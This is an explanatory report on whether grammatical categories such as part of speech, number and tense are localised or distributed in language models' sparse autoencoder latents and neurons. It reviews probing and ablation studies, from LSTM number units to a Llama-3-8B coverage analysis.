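# Localised and distributed encoding of grammar in the sparse autoencoder latents of language models

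## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what "localised" and "distributed" mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To predict well, it needs information about grammar. After "the men in the park" the verb should be "are", not "is", so a model that gets the verb right must represent somewhere in its internal state that "men" is plural. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network, trained on the internal states of the first. It rewrites each state as a short list of active units from a very large set. These units are called latents, and many of them are easy to describe. For example, one latent of an autoencoder trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet is active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

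Grammar is a harder case than bridges. An autoencoder might have one latent for nouns and another for plurals. Or it might represent "noun" only as a pattern across dozens of latents, each tied to particular words, endings or positions. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ask whether parts of speech correspond to localised units or spread over many dimensions. The same question arises for number, gender, tense and syntactic role, and the answer may differ for each.

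### Activation vectors and superposition

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector twice. The attention step adds information from the vectors of other tokens in the text. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's vector alone. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function, projects the result back and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes it as the continuous representation of a word that every layer modifies. In Llama-3-8B, the model Bondielli and colleagues studied, each token's vector has 4,096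 numbers, so a ten-token sentence has ten such vectors after every layer. The autoencoder works on these vectors, which are called activations.

Models of this kind pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "the men in the park", the model predicts the verb from the vector at "park", a singular noun, so the plurality of "men" has to reach that position through attention. A latent related to plurals could be active at "men", at "park", or at both, and its role would differ between the two positions.

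A single coordinate usually doesn't stand for a single property, such as plural or past tense. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

One problem is that coordinates can be arbitrary. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe a network with three coordinates that encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0) and "singular" as (0, 1, 0). If no nonlinear function acts on these coordinates, someone could rewrite the network's weights so that the same concepts become (0.5, −3, 2) and (1.5, 7, 4) without changing its outputs. The residual stream's coordinates can be changed in the same way. For that reason, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022),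 in *Toy Models of Superposition*, usually reserve the word "neuron" for places such as the inside of the MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately and so gives some reason to treat individual coordinates as special. In this report, "neuron" means any coordinate of the model's own activation vector, but there is less reason to expect a residual-stream coordinate to be meaningful.

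Even where coordinates are special, they are often polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has coordinates. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, and a network can assign each property one of those. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because the directions overlap and one property's presence therefore looks like a faint presence of others.

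The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that superposition requires that few properties be present at once and that the network can tolerate small errors. It adds that rare properties are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Grammatical properties are very frequent, since every word has a part of speech, so grammatical categories might have fairly clean directions of their own. But this is a guess based on toy networks, and it concerns the model's directions, which an autoencoder may not recover.

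### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, it should be possible to recover those directions from the sum. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken's group were among the first to do this for language models with sparse autoencoders. The premise has some independent support. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) decomposed activations from small models of the BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2 families into sparse sums, and scored how few directions each sum needed and how much it left unexplained. The models' token embeddings scored as much sparser than random Gaussian data, and every layer of the four BERT models tested scored as sparse, especially the first and last. The models are small and being sparser than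 random data is a weak test, but the result does concern the activations themselves.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version in two lines. For an activation *x* with *d* coordinates and a dictionary of *n* latents,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

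The left-hand equation is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset from the activation, scores the result against *n* learned templates, and uses ReLU to set negative scores to zero. The output *z* is a list of *n* activation strengths, one per latent. The right-hand equation is the decoder. Each latent corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is its direction in the model's activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder side of a latent as reading from the residual stream and the decoder side as writing into it, and points out that either may be interpretable without the other.

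Dictionaries are much larger than the vectors they describe. The one that Bondielli and colleagues used has 131,072 latents, 32 for each of the model's 4,096 coordinates, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. With so much room the network could simply copy each coordinate into a latent of its own and learn nothing, so training has to force most latents to zero. There are two common ways. One adds a penalty to the loss:

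$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latent strengths times a constant λ, so any activity adds to the loss. The other method, TopK, keeps the *k* highest scores, sets the rest to zero and trains on the squared error alone. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK partly because it fixes the number of active latents directly, and partly because the L1 penalty shrinks the strengths of latents that should be active. For example, if a single latent has a direction of length one and an accurate strength of *a*, the loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, which is always too low.

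Take an invented case with small numbers. The token is "dogs", the model's vectors have four coordinates, and a TopK autoencoder with *k* = 3 has six latents and no offset. The activation is *x* = (2.4, 0.9, 1.1, 0.4), and the encoder gives the latents scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.1. TopK keeps the three highest. Suppose that someone has looked at the texts on which these three latents are active and has labelled them accordingly:

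| Latent | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| forms of "dog" | 2.0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| plural ending | 1.5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.9, 1.2, 0) |
| noun after a determiner | 0.5 | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | (0.3, 0, 0, 0.4) |
| reconstruction | | | (2.3, 0.9, 1.2, 0.4) |

The reconstruction differs from *x* by 0.1 in two coordinates, so the squared error is 0.02. For an L1 autoencoder with the same three latents active and λ = 0.1, the loss would also include a penalty of 0.1 × (2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 0.40.

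If we add a seventh latent to the dictionary whose direction matches the whole sum, it would produce the same reconstruction by itself at a strength of about 2.77. The L1 penalty would fall from 0.40 to 0.28, and under TopK the token would use one slot instead of three. For this one token, training therefore favours a latent for the word "dogs" over a plural latent shared by thousands of nouns. Training still produces shared latents because no dictionary has room for every combination. Neither version of the loss contains anything about grammar, so when a grammatical latent appears, it is because it helped reconstruct activations sparsely.

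### The grammatical material

Much of the evidence comes from text that linguists have already annotated. Universal Dependencies is an open project that applies one annotation scheme across languages. Its collections of annotated sentences, called treebanks, covered 90 languages by the time *Universal Dependencies v2* was published in 2020. A treebank records each word's part of speech, its morphological features (such as number or tense), and its syntactic relation to other words (such as being the subject of a particular verb).

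A part of speech in this sense belongs to a word as used in a sentence, not to its dictionary entry. Levshina (2023) notes that "play" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* sorts a fixed list of 17 tags into three groups. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections are open classes, which regularly take in new words. Determiners ("the", "this"), pronouns, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, numerals, particles and the two kinds of conjunction are closed classes, with small and stable memberships. The third group contains punctuation, symbols and a leftover tag, X. The difference between open and closed classes matters for latents because a handful of latents for individual words could account for most English determiners, but not for most nouns.

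Words with the same tag can differ in morphological features such as number ("dog" and "dogs"), tense ("walk" and "walked") and case ("he" and "him"). English nouns have no grammatical gender, but Spanish nouns do. "Libro" (book) is masculine and "casa" (house) is feminine, and adjectives change to match, as in "libro blanco" and "casa blanca". According to the guidelines in *Universal features*, gender is usually a lexical property of a noun, but on adjectives, determiners and verbs it is an inflection that marks agreement with the noun. A model could memorise the gender of each noun, such as "casa", and still need something more general to handle agreement in words like "blanca".

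Experimenters favour agreement, where the form of one word depends on a feature of another, because it gives them a number to measure. They can compare the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is" after "the men in the park", change something inside the model, and compare again. It is much less obvious which output would show that the model had used the fact that "dog" is a noun.

### One real token: "growing"

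Grindrod looks up a token in the public viewer that Bricken and colleagues released with their autoencoder. The autoencoder has 4,096 latents and describes the MLP activations of a one-layer model. The token is "growing", from the phrase "growing grim" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*. Only four latents have activations large enough to show at two decimal places. The viewer gives each activation as a percentage of a maximum, so the figures do not add up to 100.

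| Latent | % of maximum | What it responds to, by its label |
|---|---|---|
| #347 | 45.44 | "grow" and its forms: "grew", "grown", "grows" |
| #3962 | 15.02 | words that lead up to "me", "myself" or "I" |
| #3139 | 12.43 | words ending in "-ing" |
| #3663 | 8.29 | physical verbs that concern the human body |

"Growing" is a verb, specifically a present participle, and no latent on the list stands for either category. The "-ing" latent is the closest, but its label suggests it would not activate on "walked", which is also a verb. The "grow" latent covers all forms of one verb. Someone who knew only that these two latents were active could infer that the token is a participle of "grow", and in that sense they describe its grammar jointly. The ending, however, looks quite localised, because a single latent represents the suffix. Two grammatical properties of the same token can therefore differ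 in whether they are localised or distributed.

Grindrod says he picked this case because it is clean. Usually more latents are active, and some are hard to interpret. The labels are also uncertain. An automatic label for #3663 mentions physical force and effort, but Grindrod found that the texts on which it is most active contain verbs that take body parts as arguments, such as "his knees flexed". Such a label summarises the contexts in which a latent is active, and Liu and Deng object that this is only a correlation. It does not show what would change in the model if the latent were inactive.

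### Probes and interventions

Two families of method go further than reading labels. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to predict a category from activations. For nouns it might be

$$p(\text{noun}) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b),$$

where *z* holds the latent strengths for a token, *w* one learned weight per latent, *b* a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The experimenter fits *w* and *b* on labelled tokens and scores the probe on others. What the score means depends on the inputs. A probe on the entire dictionary tests only whether the information is there. A probe on a single latent tests whether that latent suffices. Gao and colleagues ran the single-latent test in bulk: for each of 61 yes-or-no tasks they fitted a separate probe to every latent and kept the best.

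A probe's score can overstate how well a model encodes grammar. If "of" is always a preposition, a probe can score well by learning the word, even if the model's activations contain no trace of the category. A standard control assigns each word form a random tag and retrains the probe. If the probe does just as well on the random tags, it has been memorising words. A deeper limitation, which this control does not address, is that a probe can pick up information the model does not use in its own predictions.

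An intervention changes an activation while the model is running and records what happens to the output. Ablation sets a latent to zero. In the "dogs" example, ablating the plural latent means subtracting 1.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) from the model's activation, which turns (2.4, 0.9, 1.1, 0.4) into (2.4, 0, −0.1, 0.4). The model then continues running with the new activation. Liu and Deng note that any change in the output comes from that latent's contribution, because the experimenter alters nothing else directly. Patching gives the latent the value it had in another sentence, for instance replacing its value at "men" with its value at "man". Steering sets it to a value the experimenter chooses. Steering results need some care because, as Grindrod observes, a visible effect often requires strengths that the latent would not normally reach, and the model may start producing nonsense.

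### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who writes that a language model "encodes nouns in its latents" could mean any of several things, and they call for different evidence.

The strongest claim is that a single latent represents the category. For nouns, this latent would have to be active on nearly all nouns, including those absent from the text used to find it and rare ones unlikely to have their own latents. It would also have to be inactive on almost everything else, since a latent that is active on every token is also active on every noun. If the claim is also about function, ablating this latent alone should impair the model's processing of nouns.

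A weaker claim is that a small group of latents carries the category. Perhaps twenty latents out of 131,072 are together active on almost every noun, or a probe can predict "noun" from them about as well as from the whole dictionary. The group should do clearly better than the best single latent and much better than a random group of the same size. Even then, the group may represent a list of words rather than a category. Three latents for "the", "a" and "this" would be active on most determiners in English text, even if none of them responded to determiners in general. This can be checked by testing the group on words in the category that are not on the list.

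The information could also be spread over much of the dictionary. A probe's accuracy would then climb slowly as latents were added, with no early plateau. Removing the few hundred most useful latents would hardly reduce accuracy, since the remaining latents would compensate, and a random selection would do nearly as well as a carefully chosen one.

The remaining claim, which is compatible with any of these layouts, is that a probe can read the category from the latents but the model does not rely on them. Supporting it requires a probe that succeeds and an intervention on the same latents that does not change the relevant output, preferably alongside an intervention on other latents that does. Solinsky and Pakhomov report something like this in Pythia-70m, a very small language model in which more latents mark plural nouns than affect the verb. A null result by itself is weak evidence, because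 if two latents carry the same information, ablating either one may change nothing even though the model uses both.

In this report, "localised" means that one latent carries a category, or so few that each can be named and tested. "Distributed" means that several latents carry it jointly and none represents it alone. Even a small group can therefore be distributed, because whether any single latent is enough is a separate question from how many are needed. "Distributed" also has an older, potentially confusing use. Under superposition, a property is spread over many neurons but can still have a single direction and possibly a single latent. A 2023 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* distinguishes two strategies that are both called "distributed representation", composition and superposition. Composition is the joint use of latents, such as "grow" and "-ing" in "growing", while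 superposition concerns how many directions share the same coordinates.

### Claims about the model and claims about the dictionary

The autoencoder is separate from the language model, which runs the same without it. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense made of the units an autoencoder finds, or whether these units are a convenient description after the fact. They stay agnostic, but they take the appearance of similar units in different models as a sign that the units are more than an accident of one model.

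An accurate reconstruction from latents does not show that the latents are the model's own parts. Grindrod illustrates this with an analogy. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be duplicates, and you could recombine them to rebuild many different words. It does not follow that the columns are parts of the words' meanings, because they result from the font and from how the sheets were cut.

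A count of the latents that encode a grammatical category describes a particular dictionary. If nouns need forty latents in one dictionary, they might need ten or a hundred in another that is larger or trained with a different penalty, even for the same activations in the same model. Some known faults of learned dictionaries cause such differences. By contrast, if subtracting a direction makes the model write "is" after "the men in the park", that is a fact about the model, even though an autoencoder supplied the direction.

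A model may represent a category along a single direction even when no single latent fits that category. A linear probe can test for this on the raw activation *x*, without the autoencoder. If a probe for nouns succeeds, its weight vector *w* is one direction along which nouns separate from everything else. The dictionary may have divided that direction among dozens of latents.

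## Earlier evidence from single neurons

Several years before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model, researchers were already studying individual neurons to find where these models store grammatical information. The clearest early evidence came from recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced.

### Number units in an LSTM

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sentence one word at a time and has no attention step for looking back. It has to carry whatever it will need later in a list of memory cells. At word *t*, each cell updates its content *C* as

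$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t,$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is candidate new content and the two gates, *f* (forget) and *i* (input), take values between 0 and 1. With *f* near 1 and *i* near 0, the cell keeps what it has. With the values reversed, it overwrites. Every cell has its own gates, so one neuron can hold one piece of information across many words.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set individual neurons, or units, to zero in an English LSTM with two hidden layers of 650 units each. They ablated one unit at a time and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy". Ablating two of the units had especially large effects. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and verb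 fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, no better than guessing. Without unit 988, accuracy in the opposite case (singular subject, plural noun in between) fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Ablating unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and ablating unit 988 did so only when it was singular.

They also found that unit 1150 helps control these number units. Its activity rises between the subject and the verb and drops right after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb separates them. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so the number units keep the subject's number until the verb.

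In easier sentences, such as "the boy greets the guy", ablating any single unit did not harm performance. A linear classifier could still read the subject's number from the rest of the network, but its prediction flipped once another noun of the opposite number appeared. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten units whose encoding of number changes in this way, and ablating all ten reduced performance on the easy sentences more than ablating random sets of ten. Number was therefore localised over long distances and distributed over short ones in this model, and ablating units one at a time could have revealed only the localised encoding.

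The team reproduced the main findings after retraining the model with other random seeds and settings. However, the findings cover only one grammatical feature in one architecture. A dedicated memory cell is less necessary in a transformer, because attention can retrieve the number of "boys" where it is needed.

### Ranking neurons with a probe

Agreement gives an experimenter a verb to measure, but "noun" or "adjective" does not. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, therefore ranked neurons by how much a probe relied on them. They worked with LSTM translation models and LSTM language models. The method has five steps:

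1. Run the model on annotated text and record the activations *z* and the tag *l* for every word.
2. Train a linear probe that has one weight per neuron for each tag.
3. For each tag, sort the neurons by the absolute size of their weights.
4. Merge the lists. Take the neurons that make up the first small share of each tag's total weight, then raise that share step by step until every neuron has a place.
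5. Keep the top *k* neurons, discard the rest, and train a new probe on those *k* alone.

The probe's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 .$$

The L1 term drives many weights to zero, which favours a few focused neurons. The squared term tends to spread weight across neurons that behave alike. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and a total weight of 1 is to be divided between them. The L1 penalty is 1 however the weight is divided, but the squared penalty is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron and 0.5 if it is split evenly. The number of neurons that look important for a tag therefore depends partly on the two constants the experimenter chooses.

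For English parts of speech in the translation model, the probe reached 93.5% with all neurons. Dalvi and colleagues then tested subsets in two ways, either zeroing the other neurons and reusing the old probe, or training a new one as in step 5:

| Neurons kept | Old probe, accuracy (%) | New probe, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |
| top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 |
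| bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 |

The right column shows that even the lowest-ranked tenth of neurons contains most of the information. The information looks concentrated in the left column because the old probe did not rely on those neurons. A baseline that gives every word its most frequent tag is already right 91.6% of the time, so a probe at 93.5% may get most of its accuracy from recognising words.

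Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to four larger models, including BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They combined the neurons from all of BERT's layers, which gave 9,984 per word. A probe using 400 selected neurons predicted parts of speech with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% using all of them. In the random-tag control, the accuracy gap between real and random tags grew from 14 percentage points with all neurons to 32 with the selected 400, so the smaller probe was memorising less.

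Syntactic tasks took more neurons, with 1,000 needed to mark phrase boundaries and 1,500 for CCG supertagging, which labels each word with its detailed syntactic role. Supertagging has 1,272 tags against 44 for parts of speech, which could explain the difference by itself, but the phrase task has only 22. A comparison with random neurons also suggests that syntax is spread across more neurons. When Durrani and colleagues kept a fifth of BERT's neurons and zeroed the others, the best fifth scored 90% on parts of speech and a random fifth scored 28%. On supertagging they scored 75% and 71%, so the choice of neurons made little difference.

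### Word classes

Both groups also counted neurons per tag. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that account for a quarter of a tag's total weight, and found several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives but fewer than ten for question adverbs such as "where" and for German postpositions. Durrani and colleagues found few neurons for interjections and the word "to", and many for plural proper nouns. They concluded that closed classes are localised and open ones are more distributed.

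The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The tag for "to" covers only one word, so a neuron for that word would be enough. Interjections don't fit the explanation because they are an open class in Universal Dependencies, though they are rare in newspaper text and a probe may not find much to learn about them. Having few word forms explains the pattern about as well as being a closed class does. The counts also don't show that the models use these neurons to process grammar. Zeroing neurons in the order of the part-of-speech ranking made translations worse, but a general drop in translation quality doesn't show that the model lost information about nouns.

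### Choosing dimensions without weights

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, objected that a probe's weights are an unreliable measure of each neuron's importance, because they also depend on correlations between neurons, each neuron's variance and the regulariser. Selecting neurons by how well a probe predicts from them would be better, but it requires much more training. Choosing up to 50 neurons one at a time from the 768 in a BERT layer, and testing every candidate at each step, means training about 38,400 probes for a single property.

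Their solution was a probe that needs training only once. For each value *v* of a property (say, past tense) they fitted a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$ to the activations of all words with that value. The distribution for any subset *C* of neurons then follows by picking out the matching entries, so that

$$p(v \mid h_C) \propto p(v)\;\mathcal{N}\big(h_C;\ \mu_{v,C},\ \Sigma_{v,C}\big),$$

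where $h_C$ holds the activations of those neurons only. The search starts with the neuron that best predicts the property on held-out words and repeatedly adds the one that helps most.

Across 36 languages, about 35 neurons in the last layer of multilingual BERT captured most of the information the probe could find about a grammatical property. About 10 dimensions were enough for fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Two BERT neurons largely separated English present from past tense. These figures are estimates from a probe that assumes activations are Gaussian. Real activations often are not, and the probe then misses some of the information they contain.

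An encoding that involves thirty-five neurons need not be distributed in the sense used here. Suppose plural nouns differ from singular ones by half a standard deviation in each of 36 neurons, with independent noise. The best guess from one neuron is right about 60% of the time, while the best guess from the sum of all 36 is right about 93% of the time. Counting neurons would lead us to classify this property as distributed, even though the sum is a single direction that one latent could match. The number of neurons a method selects is therefore not enough to distinguish a property that one latent could match from one that needs several.

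### Neurons a probe needs and neurons a model uses

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested both rankings on multilingual BERT, along with a simpler one of their own that sorts neurons by how much their average values differ between, say, masculine and feminine words. They made two objections.

A good score may reflect a good probe instead of a good ranking of neurons. In some cases, especially with parts of speech, the Gaussian probe did better with its neurons ordered from worst to best than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. The Gaussian probe was memorising words, and function words are easy to memorise.

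The other objection is that a neuron can help a probe without the model relying on it. To check, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons in the middle of a run and looked at the word that BERT then predicted. A success was the right word with the wrong value, such as "made" for "makes" when the target was tense. Setting neurons to zero was useless. In layer 2 they could zero about 400 of the 768 without changing the output. Instead, they moved each selected neuron towards its average for the other value:

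$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big),$$

where $q_j(z)$ is neuron *j*'s average over words with value *z*, and $\alpha_j$ runs up to 8 for the highest-ranked neuron. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons changed the gender and kept the word in 37% of cases. Zeroing the same 50 did so in none.

The Gaussian ranking, which had picked the best small sets for probing, usually did worst here. For English tense in the last layer, it reached 41% with 120 neurons, while the weight-based ranking reached 51% with 60. This is good evidence that the two kinds of importance differ. The success of the paper's own ranking is less convincing, since it sorts neurons by the same difference that the intervention then adds. Shifting neurons by up to eight times the normal difference also shows what later layers can respond to, but they may not respond to the same things in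 ordinary text.

### Shared neurons across languages

If grammatical neurons encode more than lists of words, a multilingual model might use the same ones for several languages. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) tested 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories in multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R, a similar model. The study used different vocabulary for training and testing to rule out memorisation, and picked the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer for each language and category. On average, two languages shared about 20% of these neurons, compared with about 6.5% for random sets of 50 out of 768.

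The overlap varied by category. In the smaller XLM-R, it was statistically significant for number in 51% of language pairs, for gender in 32%, for tense in 23%, for case in 18% and for mood in 7%. The overlap was greater between related languages. The results also depended on the model. For parts of speech, the overlap was significant in 4% of pairs in multilingual BERT and 70% in the larger XLM-R.

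The study compares the overlap with chance, which doesn't show whether the shared neurons are specific to a category. Antverg and Belinkov found that in XLM-R the important neurons for almost any two combinations of language and property overlapped more than chance predicts, so some neurons may be informative whatever the language or property. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) gives separate support for sharing, based on interventions. It measures how much individual neurons mediate a model's choice of verb form, and reports that models that predict the next word share agreement neurons across languages.

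### Sparse probing

By 2023, superposition offered a possible explanation for why so many neurons seemed only partly relevant to grammar. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited probes to *k* MLP neurons and varied *k*. They tested the probes on over 100 yes-or-no tasks, including part of speech, syntactic relations and verb tense, across seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

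In early layers, small combinations of polysemantic neurons represented many properties. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average, but this varied. Some properties gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, while others split into finer properties. The pattern of errors can reveal such splits. For example, a neuron active only on plural nouns would give few false positives as a noun detector but would miss every singular noun.

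For small *k*, Gurnee and colleagues could prove that they had found the best possible set of neurons, which deals with Antverg and Belinkov's complaint about confusing rankings with probes. They also argue that a probe this small has little room to memorise and therefore better indicates what the model uses. That is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide.

### Agreement units in recent models

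Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) returned to agreement and ablation in the most extensive recent study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, which covered seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs, each made up of a grammatical sentence and a minimally different ungrammatical one, with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of residual-stream neurons whose activation strength at the last token differed most between the two kinds of sentence.

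Selecting neurons separately on two halves of the data gave sets that overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% when the labels were shuffled. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random neurons. The effect ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek, so there is little sign that these neurons matter in the DeepSeek model.

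Different kinds of agreement shared neurons. The sets of neurons for subject-verb, determiner-noun and anaphor agreement (as in "she" and "herself") overlapped with each other by 15% to 23%, and with the sets for other phenomena by 6% to 8%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the same pattern in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, more similar languages shared more neurons for subject-verb agreement.

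This is the best neuron-level evidence so far that transformers treat agreement as something like a category. It is weaker evidence of how compactly they represent it. The smallest sets tested contained 0.5 per cent of each model's neurons, or roughly 350 to 650, so a pair like units 776 and 988 would not have stood out. The method also selects neurons that react to a violation, which a neuron can do without representing "plural". Because these are residual-stream neurons, a single direction for grammatical number that is not aligned with the coordinate axes would show up in hundreds of them.

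## Parts of speech read from latents in labelled text

Each latent has its own direction, so counting latents avoids the main problem with counting neurons, which is that a single direction can show up in hundreds of them. Bondielli and colleagues counted latents for parts of speech, using text where linguists had tagged every word.

### Text, activations and probes

The labelled text is GUM, an English treebank with 14,353 sentences and 252,284 tokens from news, blogs, academic writing, legal documents and other genres. A token here is a whole word or a punctuation mark, and each has one of the 17 Universal Dependencies part-of-speech tags. The scheme records grammatical number separately, as one of 24 morphological features according to *Counting trees* (2025), so a latent that responds only to plurals could appear among the latents for nouns.

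The team ran Llama-3-8B on these sentences and took the activations after layer 30, close to the model's output. They converted these into latents with a public autoencoder from EleutherAI's *sae llama 3 8b 32x*, which has one autoencoder for each layer of the model. Of the 131,072 latents in the autoencoder they used, 130,246 were active at least once in the treebank.

Llama splits many words into pieces, while the treebank tags whole words. Bondielli and colleagues used the latents at each word's first piece, because the word's identity first becomes available there and averaging over the pieces might dilute the signal. But information flows only from left to right, so if the model splits "joggers" into "jog" and "gers", the activation at "jog" contains nothing about the ending. For such words, the probe can use only the first few letters and the preceding text.

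They then trained one probe per tag, with an L1 penalty on its weights, to separate words with that tag from all other words. They split the training text into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of words the probe picks that have the tag) and recall (the share of words with the tag that the probe picks). Scores were high for most tags, so the latents do contain information about part of speech. Yet even with the penalty, each probe used between 460 and 10,043 latents, depending on the tag.

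### Salience and coverage

To find smaller groups, the team ranked the latents for each tag by the size of their positive weights. They call this ranking salience. They then measured how much of the category the top *k* latents cover. If $T_c$ is the set of tokens with tag *c*, $L_c^{(k)}$ is the set of the top *k* latents for that tag, and $a_\ell(t)$ is the strength of latent $\ell$ on token *t*, then

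$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,\ell \in L_c^{(k)} : a_\ell(t) > 0\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if at least one of the *k* latents is active on the token and 0 otherwise, so coverage is the share of the category's tokens that activate at least one of them. The size of a tag's group, $k_c^{\star}$, is the smallest *k* for which coverage reaches 95%.

Suppose a text contains ten determiners: "the" four times, "a" twice, and "an", "this", "those" and "every" once each. A probe has ranked five latents as follows:

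| *k* | Latent | Active on | New tokens | Cov(*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the" | the, the, the, the | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | indefinite articles | a, a, an | 3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | "the" before a superlative | the | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | demonstratives | this, those | 2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | "every" and "each" | every | 1 | 1.0 |

Coverage passes 95% at the fifth latent, so $k^{\star} = 5$. Four latents would have been enough, because the third adds no coverage, but the method takes latents in order of salience and doesn't search for the smallest group. None of the five represents determiners in general.

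If we add a latent with a strength of about 3 on determiners and about 1 on every other word, it might well rank first, because a high value suggests a determiner and so is useful to a probe. Coverage only measures whether a latent is above zero, so Cov(1) would be 1.0 and $k^{\star}$ would be 1. Determiners would look perfectly localised, even though this latent is also active on every noun and verb.

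*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports some latents that are active across almost all text. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, mostly in the model Gemma 2 2B. They tested whether a token's part of speech predicts when such a latent is active. Most single tags predicted this poorly, but a broad class of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) did better. For many of these latents in early layers, this class scored about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a latent could help to cover all five tags without being specific to any one of them.

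A group can also reach high coverage by chance. The 17 groups in Bondielli and colleagues' study average about 34 latents each. If 34 latents were each active on a random tenth of all tokens, at least one would be active on any given token with probability $1 - 0.9^{34} \approx 0.97$, enough to pass the threshold for every category. The selected latents may be active much less often than that, but high coverage alone does not show that they are. The paper compares its latents with random ones on classification but not on coverage.

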